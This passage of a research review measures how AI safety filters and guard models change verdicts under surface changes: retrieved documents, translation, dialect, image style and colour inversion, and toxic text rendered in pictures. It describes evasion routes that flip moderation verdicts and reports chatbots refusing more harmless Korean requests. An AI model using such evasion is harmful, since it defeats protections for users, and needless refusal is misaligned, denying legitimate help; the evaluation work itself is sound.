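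She and colleagues have a good case that a prompt filter's verdict should stay the same when documents are added. Someone who asks for help with a crime is asking for the same thing whether or not the application has attached an encyclopedia article, and may not know that it did. The case is weaker for an output filter, because the study's policy forbids misinformation, among other things, and a document can be good evidence of whether an answer is true. An answer such as "the second method is safer" may also make sense only with the passage it refers to. Some flips on answers are therefore reasonable reactions to new evidence, so the 8.4% should not be treated as measuring the same weakness as flip rates for spelling or format.

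The researchers tried two general remedies. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The smaller GPT-oss model reached its length limit before giving a verdict in about a fifth of cases. Telling the filters to ignore retrieved passages lowered flip rates for three of the five prompt filters and all five output filters. But for four of the five prompt filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were from correct to incorrect verdicts.

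For prompts, a developer who knows which part of the input came from the user can give the filter only that part. Like the parser, this restores the original input, so the documents can't affect the verdict. But the filter then can't detect hostile instructions hidden in a document, so something else has to scan for them. Anthropic divides the work this way in Claude Code. The classifier that judges actions never receives the web pages and files the agent has read, and a separate probe scans those for attempts to hijack the agent.

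## Language, dialect and script

Translating a message changes nearly all of its tokens, and sometimes its script, without changing the request. A classifier that handles changes in capitalization and wording in English may therefore still fail in Portuguese or Hindi.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer building a support bot for a company in Brazil described a possible example. A customer had written that the time clock failed to register some employees who clocked in that day. OpenAI's moderation service gave the message a violence score of 0.356 and flagged it. The developer suspected that the verb "bater" caused the flag, because it is used in the Portuguese phrase for clocking in but also means "to beat". ChatGPT identified no problem with the same message, and another user reported that OpenAI's older, text-only moderation model didn't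 flag it either.

Nobody in the thread scored the English translation, so it's unclear whether Portuguese caused the error. A later commenter got a violence score of 0.35 for an English request to answer in the style of *The Simpsons*. The developer decided to ignore the service's flag and block only scores above 0.5. That lets this customer's message through, but also any real threat that scores between the service's own cut-off and 0.5.

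### How English training carries over

A classifier can work in a language missing from its safety training if its underlying language model has already learned that language. Developers have built multilingual classifiers on XLM-R, a model trained on unlabeled text in 100 languages. In such a model, sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations even in different languages, partly because languages share names, borrowed words and scripts. Safety training teaches the classifier to label one region of this shared representation space "unsafe", so it correctly labels a translated threat if the translation's representation falls in that region.

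An invented example shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the model sums up each message in two numbers: x, for how much it concerns hurting someone, and y, for how far its language is from English. For English messages, y is always 0. The classifier computes the log-odds that a message is unsafe as

log-odds = 2x + wy − 3

and blocks the message if the result is at least 0. An English threat with x = 2.5 gets log-odds of 2. Its Portuguese translation has x = 2.4 and y = 5, so with w = 0 it gets 1.8 and the verdict carries over. But training on English alone can't correct w, because y is 0 in every example. If w happens to start at −0.4, it stays there, and the translation gets −0.2 and passes.

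In this example, x shifts by the same 2 units for every Portuguese message, so a separate threshold for Portuguese would correct the error. If the model has barely learned a language, no threshold helps, because x is about the same for threats and harmless messages.

Safety training in English transfers only partly to other languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two guard models built on the same language model. The one trained on English safety data averaged 64.2 out of 100 across languages, and the one trained on multilingual data averaged 81.7. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual prompt filter, argues that a guard model may be able to reason across languages and still fail outside English because its training gave it no practice at drawing the line between safe and unsafe in those languages.

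### Where the transfer breaks

Rarer languages have less text for a language model to learn from, and far less labeled safety data. According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama Guard supports eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Many developers fill the gap by machine-translating English safety data and keeping the labels. *PolyGuard* (2025) presents guard models trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and Krasnodębska and colleagues note that this data relies heavily on machine translation.

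If a harmful prompt loses its harmful meaning in translation, its label becomes wrong. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found such errors in MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages that researchers use to test chatbots. For example, a prompt about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. The same error in a training set would teach a classifier to block harmless questions about warming up a car. These errors are most likely in languages where data is already scarce. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 out of 100 on well-resourced languages but 79.4 on low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4.

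Translated data can also leave out the ordinary senses of a word. If a classifier's Portuguese examples are mostly threats translated from English, "bater" will usually mean "hit" in them and seldom appear in "bater ponto" ("clock in"). This may be what happened to the Brazilian customer, but only OpenAI could check.

Tokenizers also tend to split words from rarer languages into more pieces. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, suspect that this caused their classifier's poor results in Icelandic, whose words take many forms.

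Some messages combine two languages in ways that neither language's training data covers well. People in multilingual societies often switch languages within a sentence, or write one language in another's script. Romanized Hindi, which is written in Latin letters, shares almost no tokens with the same words in Devanagari, the usual script, and its spelling varies.

### Hate speech in eleven languages

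In 2022, Röttger and colleagues extended their English HateCheck test to ten more languages, creating Multilingual HateCheck. Like the original, it includes both hateful text and harmless text that resembles it. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the sentences. The test predates current guard models, but researchers still use its sentences.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available classifiers on English and multilingual versions of two groups of sentences. The first group was harmless but looked hateful, such as sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. The second contained implicit hate, which uses no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows the two strongest classifiers, PolyGuard (seven billion parameters) and Qwen3Guard (eight billion). Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119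 languages.

AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators on the same sentences, and guessing would also score 0.5 on that measure.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, harmless blocked | Qwen3Guard, hate missed | PolyGuard, harmless blocked | PolyGuard, hate missed | Qwen3Guard, AUC | PolyGuard, AUC | Annotators |
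|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 25.1% | 10.0% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 26.1% | 11.4% | 59.1% | 1.4% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 25.6% | 12.3% | 63.6% | 3.6% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
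| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanized) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the implicit hate in English and 77.1% in romanized Hindi. Both classifiers had their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, but those rates are misleading on their own because the classifiers could barely distinguish hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones (AUC 0.54). A lower threshold would catch more hate only by blocking nearly as much additional harmless text.

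Using a larger model widened the gap between the best and worst languages. Replacing Qwen3Guard's 0.6-billion-parameter version with the larger one in the table raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.84 in English, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and left it at 0.54 in romanized Hindi.

The Hindi sentences exist only in Latin letters, so the test can't separate the effect of the script from that of the language. It does show that script affects word lists, because a list with Hindi entries in Devanagari matched none of the sentences and so missed all the hateful ones.

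A small toxicity classifier built on XLM-R had the other problem, in which all the scores shift between languages. Its typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, a difference of about 5 units of log-odds, so the same threshold had very different effects in the two languages. Its training data included French but not Portuguese. However, missing training data doesn't reliably raise scores. The classifier had no Dutch or Polish data either, and it blocked harmless text slightly less often in those languages than in French. A separate threshold for each language would even out its errors between languages but wouldn't make it accurate, since its AUC was no higher than 0.64 in any language.

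The sentences aren't exact translations of one another, so these percentages aren't flip rates. The guard models were also working outside their usual task of judging requests to AI systems under a broad safety policy. But native speakers judged the Hindi sentences well, so difficult sentences can't explain the Hindi result. The French labels, however, are in dispute, because annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful.

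Even if a classifier were equally accurate in every language, its measured error rates would differ by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, the gap between the best and worst measured rates would average 9.2 percentage points in a test with 100 sentences per language, and 4.6 points with 400. The Arabic and Hindi results are far outside the range expected from chance, but the order of the European languages may be mostly noise.

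Smaller tests of other filters also find problems outside English. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guard models' verdicts on chatbot answers with those of human annotators, who read the answers in Korean translation. Qwen Guard agreed with the annotators on 100% of cases in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. Each language had only 50 cases, so the true rate for Swahili could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a Polish filter, reports that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts under their own policies. This comparison was made by the developers of a competing filter, and it included no matching English prompts, so it can't show how much of the error comes from Polish.

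### Dialects

Classifiers can also treat a dialect as a sign of harm. In a 2019 study reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found bias in the same direction that year in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

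Part of this problem comes from the labels, and a shortage of English data can't explain it. When Sap and colleagues told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A classifier trained on labels from people who misjudge a dialect learns their mistakes, and more data labeled the same way won't correct them.

Both studies predate guard models. Among newer filters, OpenAI's moderation service did much worse on Singlish than *LionGuard 2*, a filter built for Singapore. The comparison didn't include the same messages in standard English, so the gap could come from differences in the filters' policies as well as from dialect.

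### A translated request and an unchanged action

Guard models that check AI agents allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can translate the user's request without changing the action being judged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took the instructions they had reworded in English and translated them into French, German, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. They kept the agent's earlier steps, its proposed action and the correct label unchanged.

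The table gives average pair flip rates in percentage points, after subtracting each guard's flips under the placebo change.

| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small general-purpose models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four models trained to judge agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

Flips became more common as the languages became rarer, and every guard that was sensitive to rewording was more sensitive to translation. Amharic is the only one of the five languages written in a non-Latin script, so its result may partly reflect the script. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested only in French, German and Turkish, had an excess flip rate of at most 1.1 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash never flipped, but the English test had shown that it could reach its verdicts without the request.

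Translation affected the guards' errors differently. Nemotron Nano 9B missed more harmful actions in all five languages, and in Amharic its recall fell by 7.4 points from an already poor 54%. The share of harmless actions that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B blocked rose by 5.0 points in Amharic. ShieldAgent departed from its English verdicts most often, on 12.1% of actions in Swahili, but it became more accurate, as its false-positive rate fell by 3.8 to 7.6 points in every language with no significant loss of recall.

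Much of the effect came from a few requests. When the researchers translated a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12%. An average flip rate of a few percent can therefore mean that most users notice nothing while a few can't get their task done. The test has only 58 instructions, so the averages depend heavily on which ones it includes.

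Demirkiran and Ernstberger suspect that some guards react to a mismatch between the foreign-language request and the agent's notes, which often repeat the request in English. TS-Guard's results fit this explanation, with 4.1 points of excess flips on steps where the agent had restated the request and 2.4 on the others. AgentDoG had 2.4 points on steps with a restatement and 7.2 on the others, which is consistent with the guard treating the foreign-language request itself as suspicious. The researchers had predicted AgentDoG's pattern and proposed the mismatch explanation only after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

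### CREST: thirteen languages to cover a hundred

Labeling or translating a full training set in every language would be expensive, so Bansal and Mishra's CREST classifier relies on transfer between related languages. They first translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R. They then averaged the representations of all the prompts in each language to get one point per language, and used a standard clustering method to sort the points into eight groups.

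They then picked one or two languages from each group, 13 in total: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They machine-translated an English safety dataset with 30,000 training examples into the other 12 languages and trained a smaller and a larger version of XLM-R on the result. The 100 languages that CREST is said to cover are those XLM-R had already been trained on. The main evaluation tested 24 of them.

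The next table compares the average F1, out of 100, of CREST and three other classifiers on machine translations of the same six test sets. The English averages for the other three come from their published scores on the individual sets. The last column gives F1 on a separate set of prompts that mix several languages.

| Classifier | English | French | Italian | German | Portuguese | Spanish | Mixed languages |
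|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 85.8 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 76.9 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5B | 87.3 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| DuoGuard, 0.5B | 73.2 | 73.8 | 61.4 | 76.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 53.1 |
| CREST, smaller | 83.7 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 93.2 |
| CREST, larger | 86.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 92.5 |

The larger version of CREST lost at most about a point in French, Italian and Portuguese, which weren't among its training languages. Mixing languages hurt Llama Guard 3 and DuoGuard much more than translation into any one of these languages did. CREST did better on the mixed prompts than on ordinary English ones, which may partly reflect a tendency to block. The mixed set comes from research on harmful prompts, and a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test with no harmless prompts.

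The researchers also tested 11 rarer languages that CREST hadn't been trained on. The smaller version scored lowest in Thai (77.7), Icelandic (78.5) and Hausa (79.1), and highest in Javanese (85.7). The larger version's scores varied less, from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese and Slovenian.

F1 makes some of these gaps look smaller than they are. On a test with only harmful prompts, such as HarmBench, precision is always 1, and with recall R the formula reduces to

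F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

On HarmBench, the smaller CREST scored 80.9 in English and 70.9 in Thai, which means it caught about 68% of the English prompts and 55% of the Thai ones.

Clustering helped, though not equally everywhere. On six Indic languages, a version of CREST trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3, while one trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the two versions scored nearly the same, with 85.1 for Hindi and 85.8 for Chinese. Training on both languages gave the best results, averaging 87.6 on the Indic group and 87.4 on the other. A comparison with 13 randomly chosen languages would show how much of CREST's success comes from choosing the languages well and how much from using more of them.

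Transfer can work about as well as training on the target language. For Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored 86.1 and a Sindhi-trained one 85.6. For Assamese, the Hindi-trained model scored 83.9 and an Assamese-trained one 84.7. But all of this training and test data came from machine translation, so the model may have learned to handle translated text better than text people write themselves. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test not built by translation, the smaller CREST model scored 69.4 and the larger one 56.8, both below DuoGuard's 76.6. Bansal and Mishra cite this result as a sign of what translated data misses.

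### What chatbots refuse

Studies of safety across languages often measure how many harmful prompts a chatbot answers. This is different from measuring how a classifier labels those prompts, because the chatbot's refusals also depend on its own training.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models with different settings for how randomly they pick words, making 61 configurations in all. They gave each configuration every MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million answers. Twenty-two configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English, although many researchers expect chatbots to be least safe in languages with little training data. The result is less widespread than that number suggests, because 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok, four of DeepSeek and two of Claude. Grok models answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.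 Misunderstanding explains little of this difference, since only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed that it hadn't understood the prompt.

To separate the causes of an unsafe answer, the researchers fitted a statistical model from educational testing:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is the chatbot's general safety, and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. α is how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. A chatbot can therefore be safer on average in Javanese than in English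 but still be unusually weak on particular Javanese prompts.

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. The models answered unsafely 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap had largely closed for frontier models but remained for some others, at 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper says the gap was within 1 point for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgments, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English.

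Neither MultiJail study tested a separate classifier, so neither shows that prompt or output filters now work equally well across languages. A chatbot that can barely write Javanese may fail to give useful help with a crime, which counts as safe, but a filter with the same weakness may let the request through. The two systems can also differ on harmless text, as in the Brazilian case, where the moderation service flagged a message that ChatGPT accepted.

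### Translation as a label-preserving change

Most of these comparisons assume that a translated prompt deserves the same verdict as the original. This often holds, but less reliably than when only the capitalization changes. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) checked 19 harmful prompts that a chatbot had accepted in Latvian and found that 2 had become harmless in translation. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's translations, of which 40 were rated poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations distort the results for individual prompts more than they distort the averages.

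A good translation can still change how threatening a prompt seems. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a slur with no local equivalent. Five of the 12 had also become less threatening, less specific or different in formality. A classifier that scores such a prompt lower may be responding correctly to what a local reader would understand.

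Translating an attack can also make it less effective. In the main *ROK-FORTRESS* experiment, Lee and colleagues took prompts that experts had refined to get past chatbots' safeguards in English and translated them into Korean. The chatbots' harm scores were about 10 points lower on average in Korean. When the researchers removed the tricks and left only the direct requests, the average difference in compliance rates between the two languages shrank to 0.9 points. Closed models still complied less often in Korean, but the five open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points on average. Much of the apparent safety in Korean probably came from tricks that no longer worked. Some of it came from caution, since some chatbots also refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English.

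Writers can also adapt a translated prompt to a place, for example by replacing an American agency with its Korean counterpart. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, this lowered harm scores by about 4 more points. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that attacks using local versions succeeded less often against most leading open models but more often against two others. Adapting a prompt therefore doesn't make a test consistently easier or harder. It also changes the content, so a different verdict can't be attributed to language alone.

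The correct verdict may depend on the country. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions and generates test prompts directly in each language. This avoids translation errors, but a prompt in one language has no exact equivalent in another, so the test can measure a classifier's accuracy but not whether its verdict changes when the same prompt is put in another language. The right labels are also uncertain, because five language models chose them by vote, and native speakers who checked a sample agreed with 81.6% of them on average.

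## Image filters: style, rendering and text inside pictures

An image filter receives a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. Converting a color photograph to black and white changes most of these numbers, although people can still see that the scene is the same. The surface form of an image includes its size, compression, cropping, colors and artistic style, and whether it came from a camera or an AI image generator. It also includes the font and layout of any writing in the picture.

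Some of these changes happen before the filter classifies the image. Phones and websites compress pictures, which discards fine detail, and many classifiers shrink every image to a fixed size. If a classifier works at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, a badge 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to fewer than six pixels wide. The classifier may then miss a symbol that a person would notice at once.

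### Comparing an image with forbidden concepts

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with an output filter but did not document how the filter worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design from the code. The filter relies on a CLIP model, which turns a picture or a phrase into a vector, a list of numbers. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the vector of a phrase can represent a forbidden concept.

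The filter measures how close an image vector a is to a concept vector b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a forbidden concept has the vector (5, 12), with length 13, and an image has the vector (4, 3), with length 5. Their similarity is (20 + 36) / 65, or 0.86, so a filter with a threshold of 0.80 blocks the image. Suppose an oil painting of the same scene has the vector (12, 5), also with length 13. Its similarity to the concept is (60 + 60) / 169, or 0.71, so the filter allows it. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers. The filter repeats the calculation for every forbidden concept and blocks the image if any similarity passes the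 threshold for that concept.

Stable Diffusion's filter had 17 forbidden concepts, each with its own threshold. It also had three "special care" concepts, all depictions of children. If an image was close to one of these, the filter lowered the 17 thresholds, which made it stricter.

The developers had published the concept vectors but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues computed vectors for many candidate phrases, which let them recover 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and find near matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content, so the filter had no concept vectors for violence or gore. It missed such images however they were rendered, so these misses reflect a gap in coverage rather than a flip.

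The filter also blocked harmless images because of unexpected associations in CLIP. It rejected 8 of 15 generated pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had placed pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts.

### Web images and generated images

Developers trained many older filters on pictures from the web and now use them to check the output of image generators. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works, using 5,060 images from LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, and 5,086 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Three of the researchers labeled the images as safe or unsafe under a policy with 11 categories. Their agreement was only moderate, which limits how well any classifier could match the labels.

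The study tested five small classifiers and three vision-language models (language models that also accept images). The table gives F1 for sexual images, which more classifiers covered than any other category.

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
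| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

NSFW Detector and MultiHeaded both add a small trained layer to CLIP, but NSFW Detector was trained on web images and MultiHeaded on generated ones. Each did better on the kind of image it was trained on. This suggests that NSFW Detector's F1 dropped on generated images because they were unfamiliar, not because generated images are harder in general. But the two collections contain different scenes, so the changes in F1 aren't flip rates.

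Qu and colleagues found that many of the misclassified generated images were in an artistic style or were grids of small pictures. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took 40 unsafe web images that the classifiers had judged correctly. They made six versions of each in increasingly strong oil-painting styles and three versions arranged as grids. They then discarded variants whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and their 153 variants for the final test. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grids larger.

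This is close to a proper flip test, though it is small. The researchers started only with images that the classifiers had judged correctly, so flips could only lower accuracy. A control, such as running each image through the generator without changing its style, would have shown how many flips came from the processing alone.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the labels on 59.0% of images, a classifier from earlier research on unsafe generated images matched them on 73.5%, and a moderation service matched them on 89.2%. Stable Diffusion's filter probably scored lower partly because it checks only for sexual content.

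### Noise, blur and changes of color

Very faint random noise had little effect on the classifiers in *UnsafeBench*. The noise changed no pixel value by more than about 1% of its range, and each small classifier kept its correct verdict on at least 99.9% of the images. LLaVA kept its correct verdict on 94.5% of web images and 95.9% of generated ones. Since noise this faint barely alters an image, a few percent of LLaVA's verdicts may flip for no visible reason.

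The results were worse for larger changes. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) sent about 600,000 requests to image moderation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Its main comparison used 1,000 pornographic images and counted how many of the ones a service had flagged became "safe" after a change, which is a pair flip rate in one direction.

| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
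|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Red, green and blue exchanged | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Colors inverted, as in a negative | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |

Converting images to black and white flipped the verdict on 17 images for Amazon, 11 for Google and 38 for OpenAI. These numbers are small, and without a placebo some of the flips may be noise. Inverting the colors flipped 44% of Amazon's verdicts, which is far too many for noise to explain. Adding enough scattered black and white pixels to change the image noticeably flipped 46% of Amazon's verdicts, 32% of Google's and 30% of OpenAI's.

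OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o, a large vision-language model. The service changed its verdict less often than Amazon's on inverted images but more often than either competitor's on black-and-white ones, so a large underlying model doesn't guarantee a more consistent filter.

Alecci and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service on other collections. Converting images to black and white flipped 16.3% of its "unsafe" verdicts on *UnsafeBench* and 13.6% on a collection of memes, compared with 4.2% on the pornographic images. They conclude that robustness depends on the type of content. Another explanation is that more of the flagged images in the other two collections may have been close to the threshold for flagging. The service had originally flagged only 23% of the *UnsafeBench* images and 12% of the memes, compared with 91% of the pornographic images. Comparing images with similar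 original scores would help separate the two explanations.

The study didn't count harmless images whose label changed to "unsafe", so it can't show whether people who post black-and-white photographs face more false blocks. It also didn't test compression, which affects almost every image online. The nearest evidence comes from *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025), in which models classified pictures as private or public. LLaVA was the most stable of three models under compression, noise and changes of brightness.

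### Guard models that read images

Some guard models now classify text and images together. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes one, Llama Guard 4, as accepting prompts that mix the two. Such a model can use more context than a small image classifier, but the text next to an image can also mislead it.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose models and specialized guards for this. One test replaced the original pictures with blank ones, so that the input contained nothing harmful. Another paired harmless pictures with harmless instructions whose wording often accompanies harmful pictures. A third used pictures and texts that were each harmless alone but harmful together. An example would be a photograph of a building's emergency exits with the question "Which of these would be easiest to block?" The table shows eight of the models.

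| Model | Blank images flagged | Harmless images with suspicious wording flagged | Harmful combinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 37% | 71% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 25% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 19% | 25% | 37% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, trained as a guard | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 0% | 74% | 73% |
| OmniGuard 7B | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| MultiGuard | 79% | 84% | 51% |
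| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 99% | 79% | 69% |

OmniGuard looks very steady in the first two columns, but it missed 92% of the harmful combinations. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73% of them but flagged about as many harmless images when the wording was suspicious. MultiGuard and the smallest Qwen model flagged most blank images, so some of their apparent success at catching harmful content comes only from a tendency to answer "unsafe". Gemini and MiMo did best overall. Safety training made the larger Qwen model flag more harmful combinations, but also more blank and harmless images.

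An image guard also needs to change its verdict when a small visible detail changes the correct label. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,510 pairs of images. Each pair contains an unsafe image and a copy from which an editing model removed only what made it unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. Eight vision-language models judged each image against a written policy, and their accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 73.0%. Giving both images in every pair the same verdict would score 50%. The most common error was to call both images safe. GPT-4o detected 39% of the unsafe images.

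Part of the problem is how these models turn images into vectors. Helbling and colleagues examined LLaVA 1.5, which uses CLIP for this step, and found that it misjudged the two images more often when their CLIP vectors were more similar. If two images have almost the same vector, later steps have little information to tell them apart, however clear the policy is. The same would be true of a filter like Stable Diffusion's, which uses only the vector.

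The editing model produced the pairs, so a classifier might have detected traces of editing instead of the missing weapon. Such traces would have made the test easier, though, and the models still did poorly. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) also uses matched safe and unsafe images, but judges them under several policies. It found that existing guards didn't adapt well when the policy changed.

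### Toxic text shown as a picture

People often post text as a screenshot or a meme. The filter has to find and recognize the letters before it can classify the text, so changing the font or layout can change the result even when the wording is identical.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, used a testing tool called OASIS to measure whether moderation services still detect toxic text when it appears in a picture. They examined 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, and found 240 in which users had altered toxic content, apparently to avoid moderation. From these they derived 21 metamorphic relations, which are rules for how an output should behave when the input changes in a given way. Under each rule, text that a service labels toxic should keep that label when it appears in a picture with a particular alteration. Five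 of the alterations affect individual letters, seven the layout, and nine the whole picture.

The researchers applied the relations to English and Chinese texts and tested commercial services from five companies in March 2023. They also tested a research pipeline, in which one program extracts the text from a picture and a BERT classifier classifies that text. Because they used only texts that the service had already classified as toxic, the error rates are pair flip rates from blocked to allowed. The table averages the published rates, giving each kind of change equal weight. The first four columns of numbers are for abusive text.

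| Service | Letters | Layout | Whole picture | All 21 changes | All 21, pornographic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 66% | 54% | 56% | 56% |
| Microsoft | 53% | 55% | 40% | 48% | 46% |
| Alibaba | 46% | 71% | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Baidu | 35% | 59% | 68% | 57% | 58% |
| Tencent | 32% | 39% | 47% | 41% | 42% |
| Research pipeline | 95% | 76% | 86% | 85% | not tested |

Error rates varied widely around these averages. On abusive text, every commercial service had an error rate of 4% or less for at least one change and 100% for at least one other. The low rates show that the services could read text in pictures, so the high rates can't be explained just by the text being in a picture. The research pipeline did much worse, with a lowest error rate of 44%. It may have made some of its errors even on unaltered text in a picture, which the researchers didn't test separately.

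Weighting every change equally also makes the services look worse than they would on the posts the researchers collected. Scribbles over the text appeared in 46% of the altered posts but flipped only 6% to 34% of the commercial services' verdicts on abusive text. Weighting each change by how often it appeared in those posts lowers the services' average flip rates from 41–62% to 33–52%. All the published rates are even-numbered percentages, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so differences of a few points between companies mean little.

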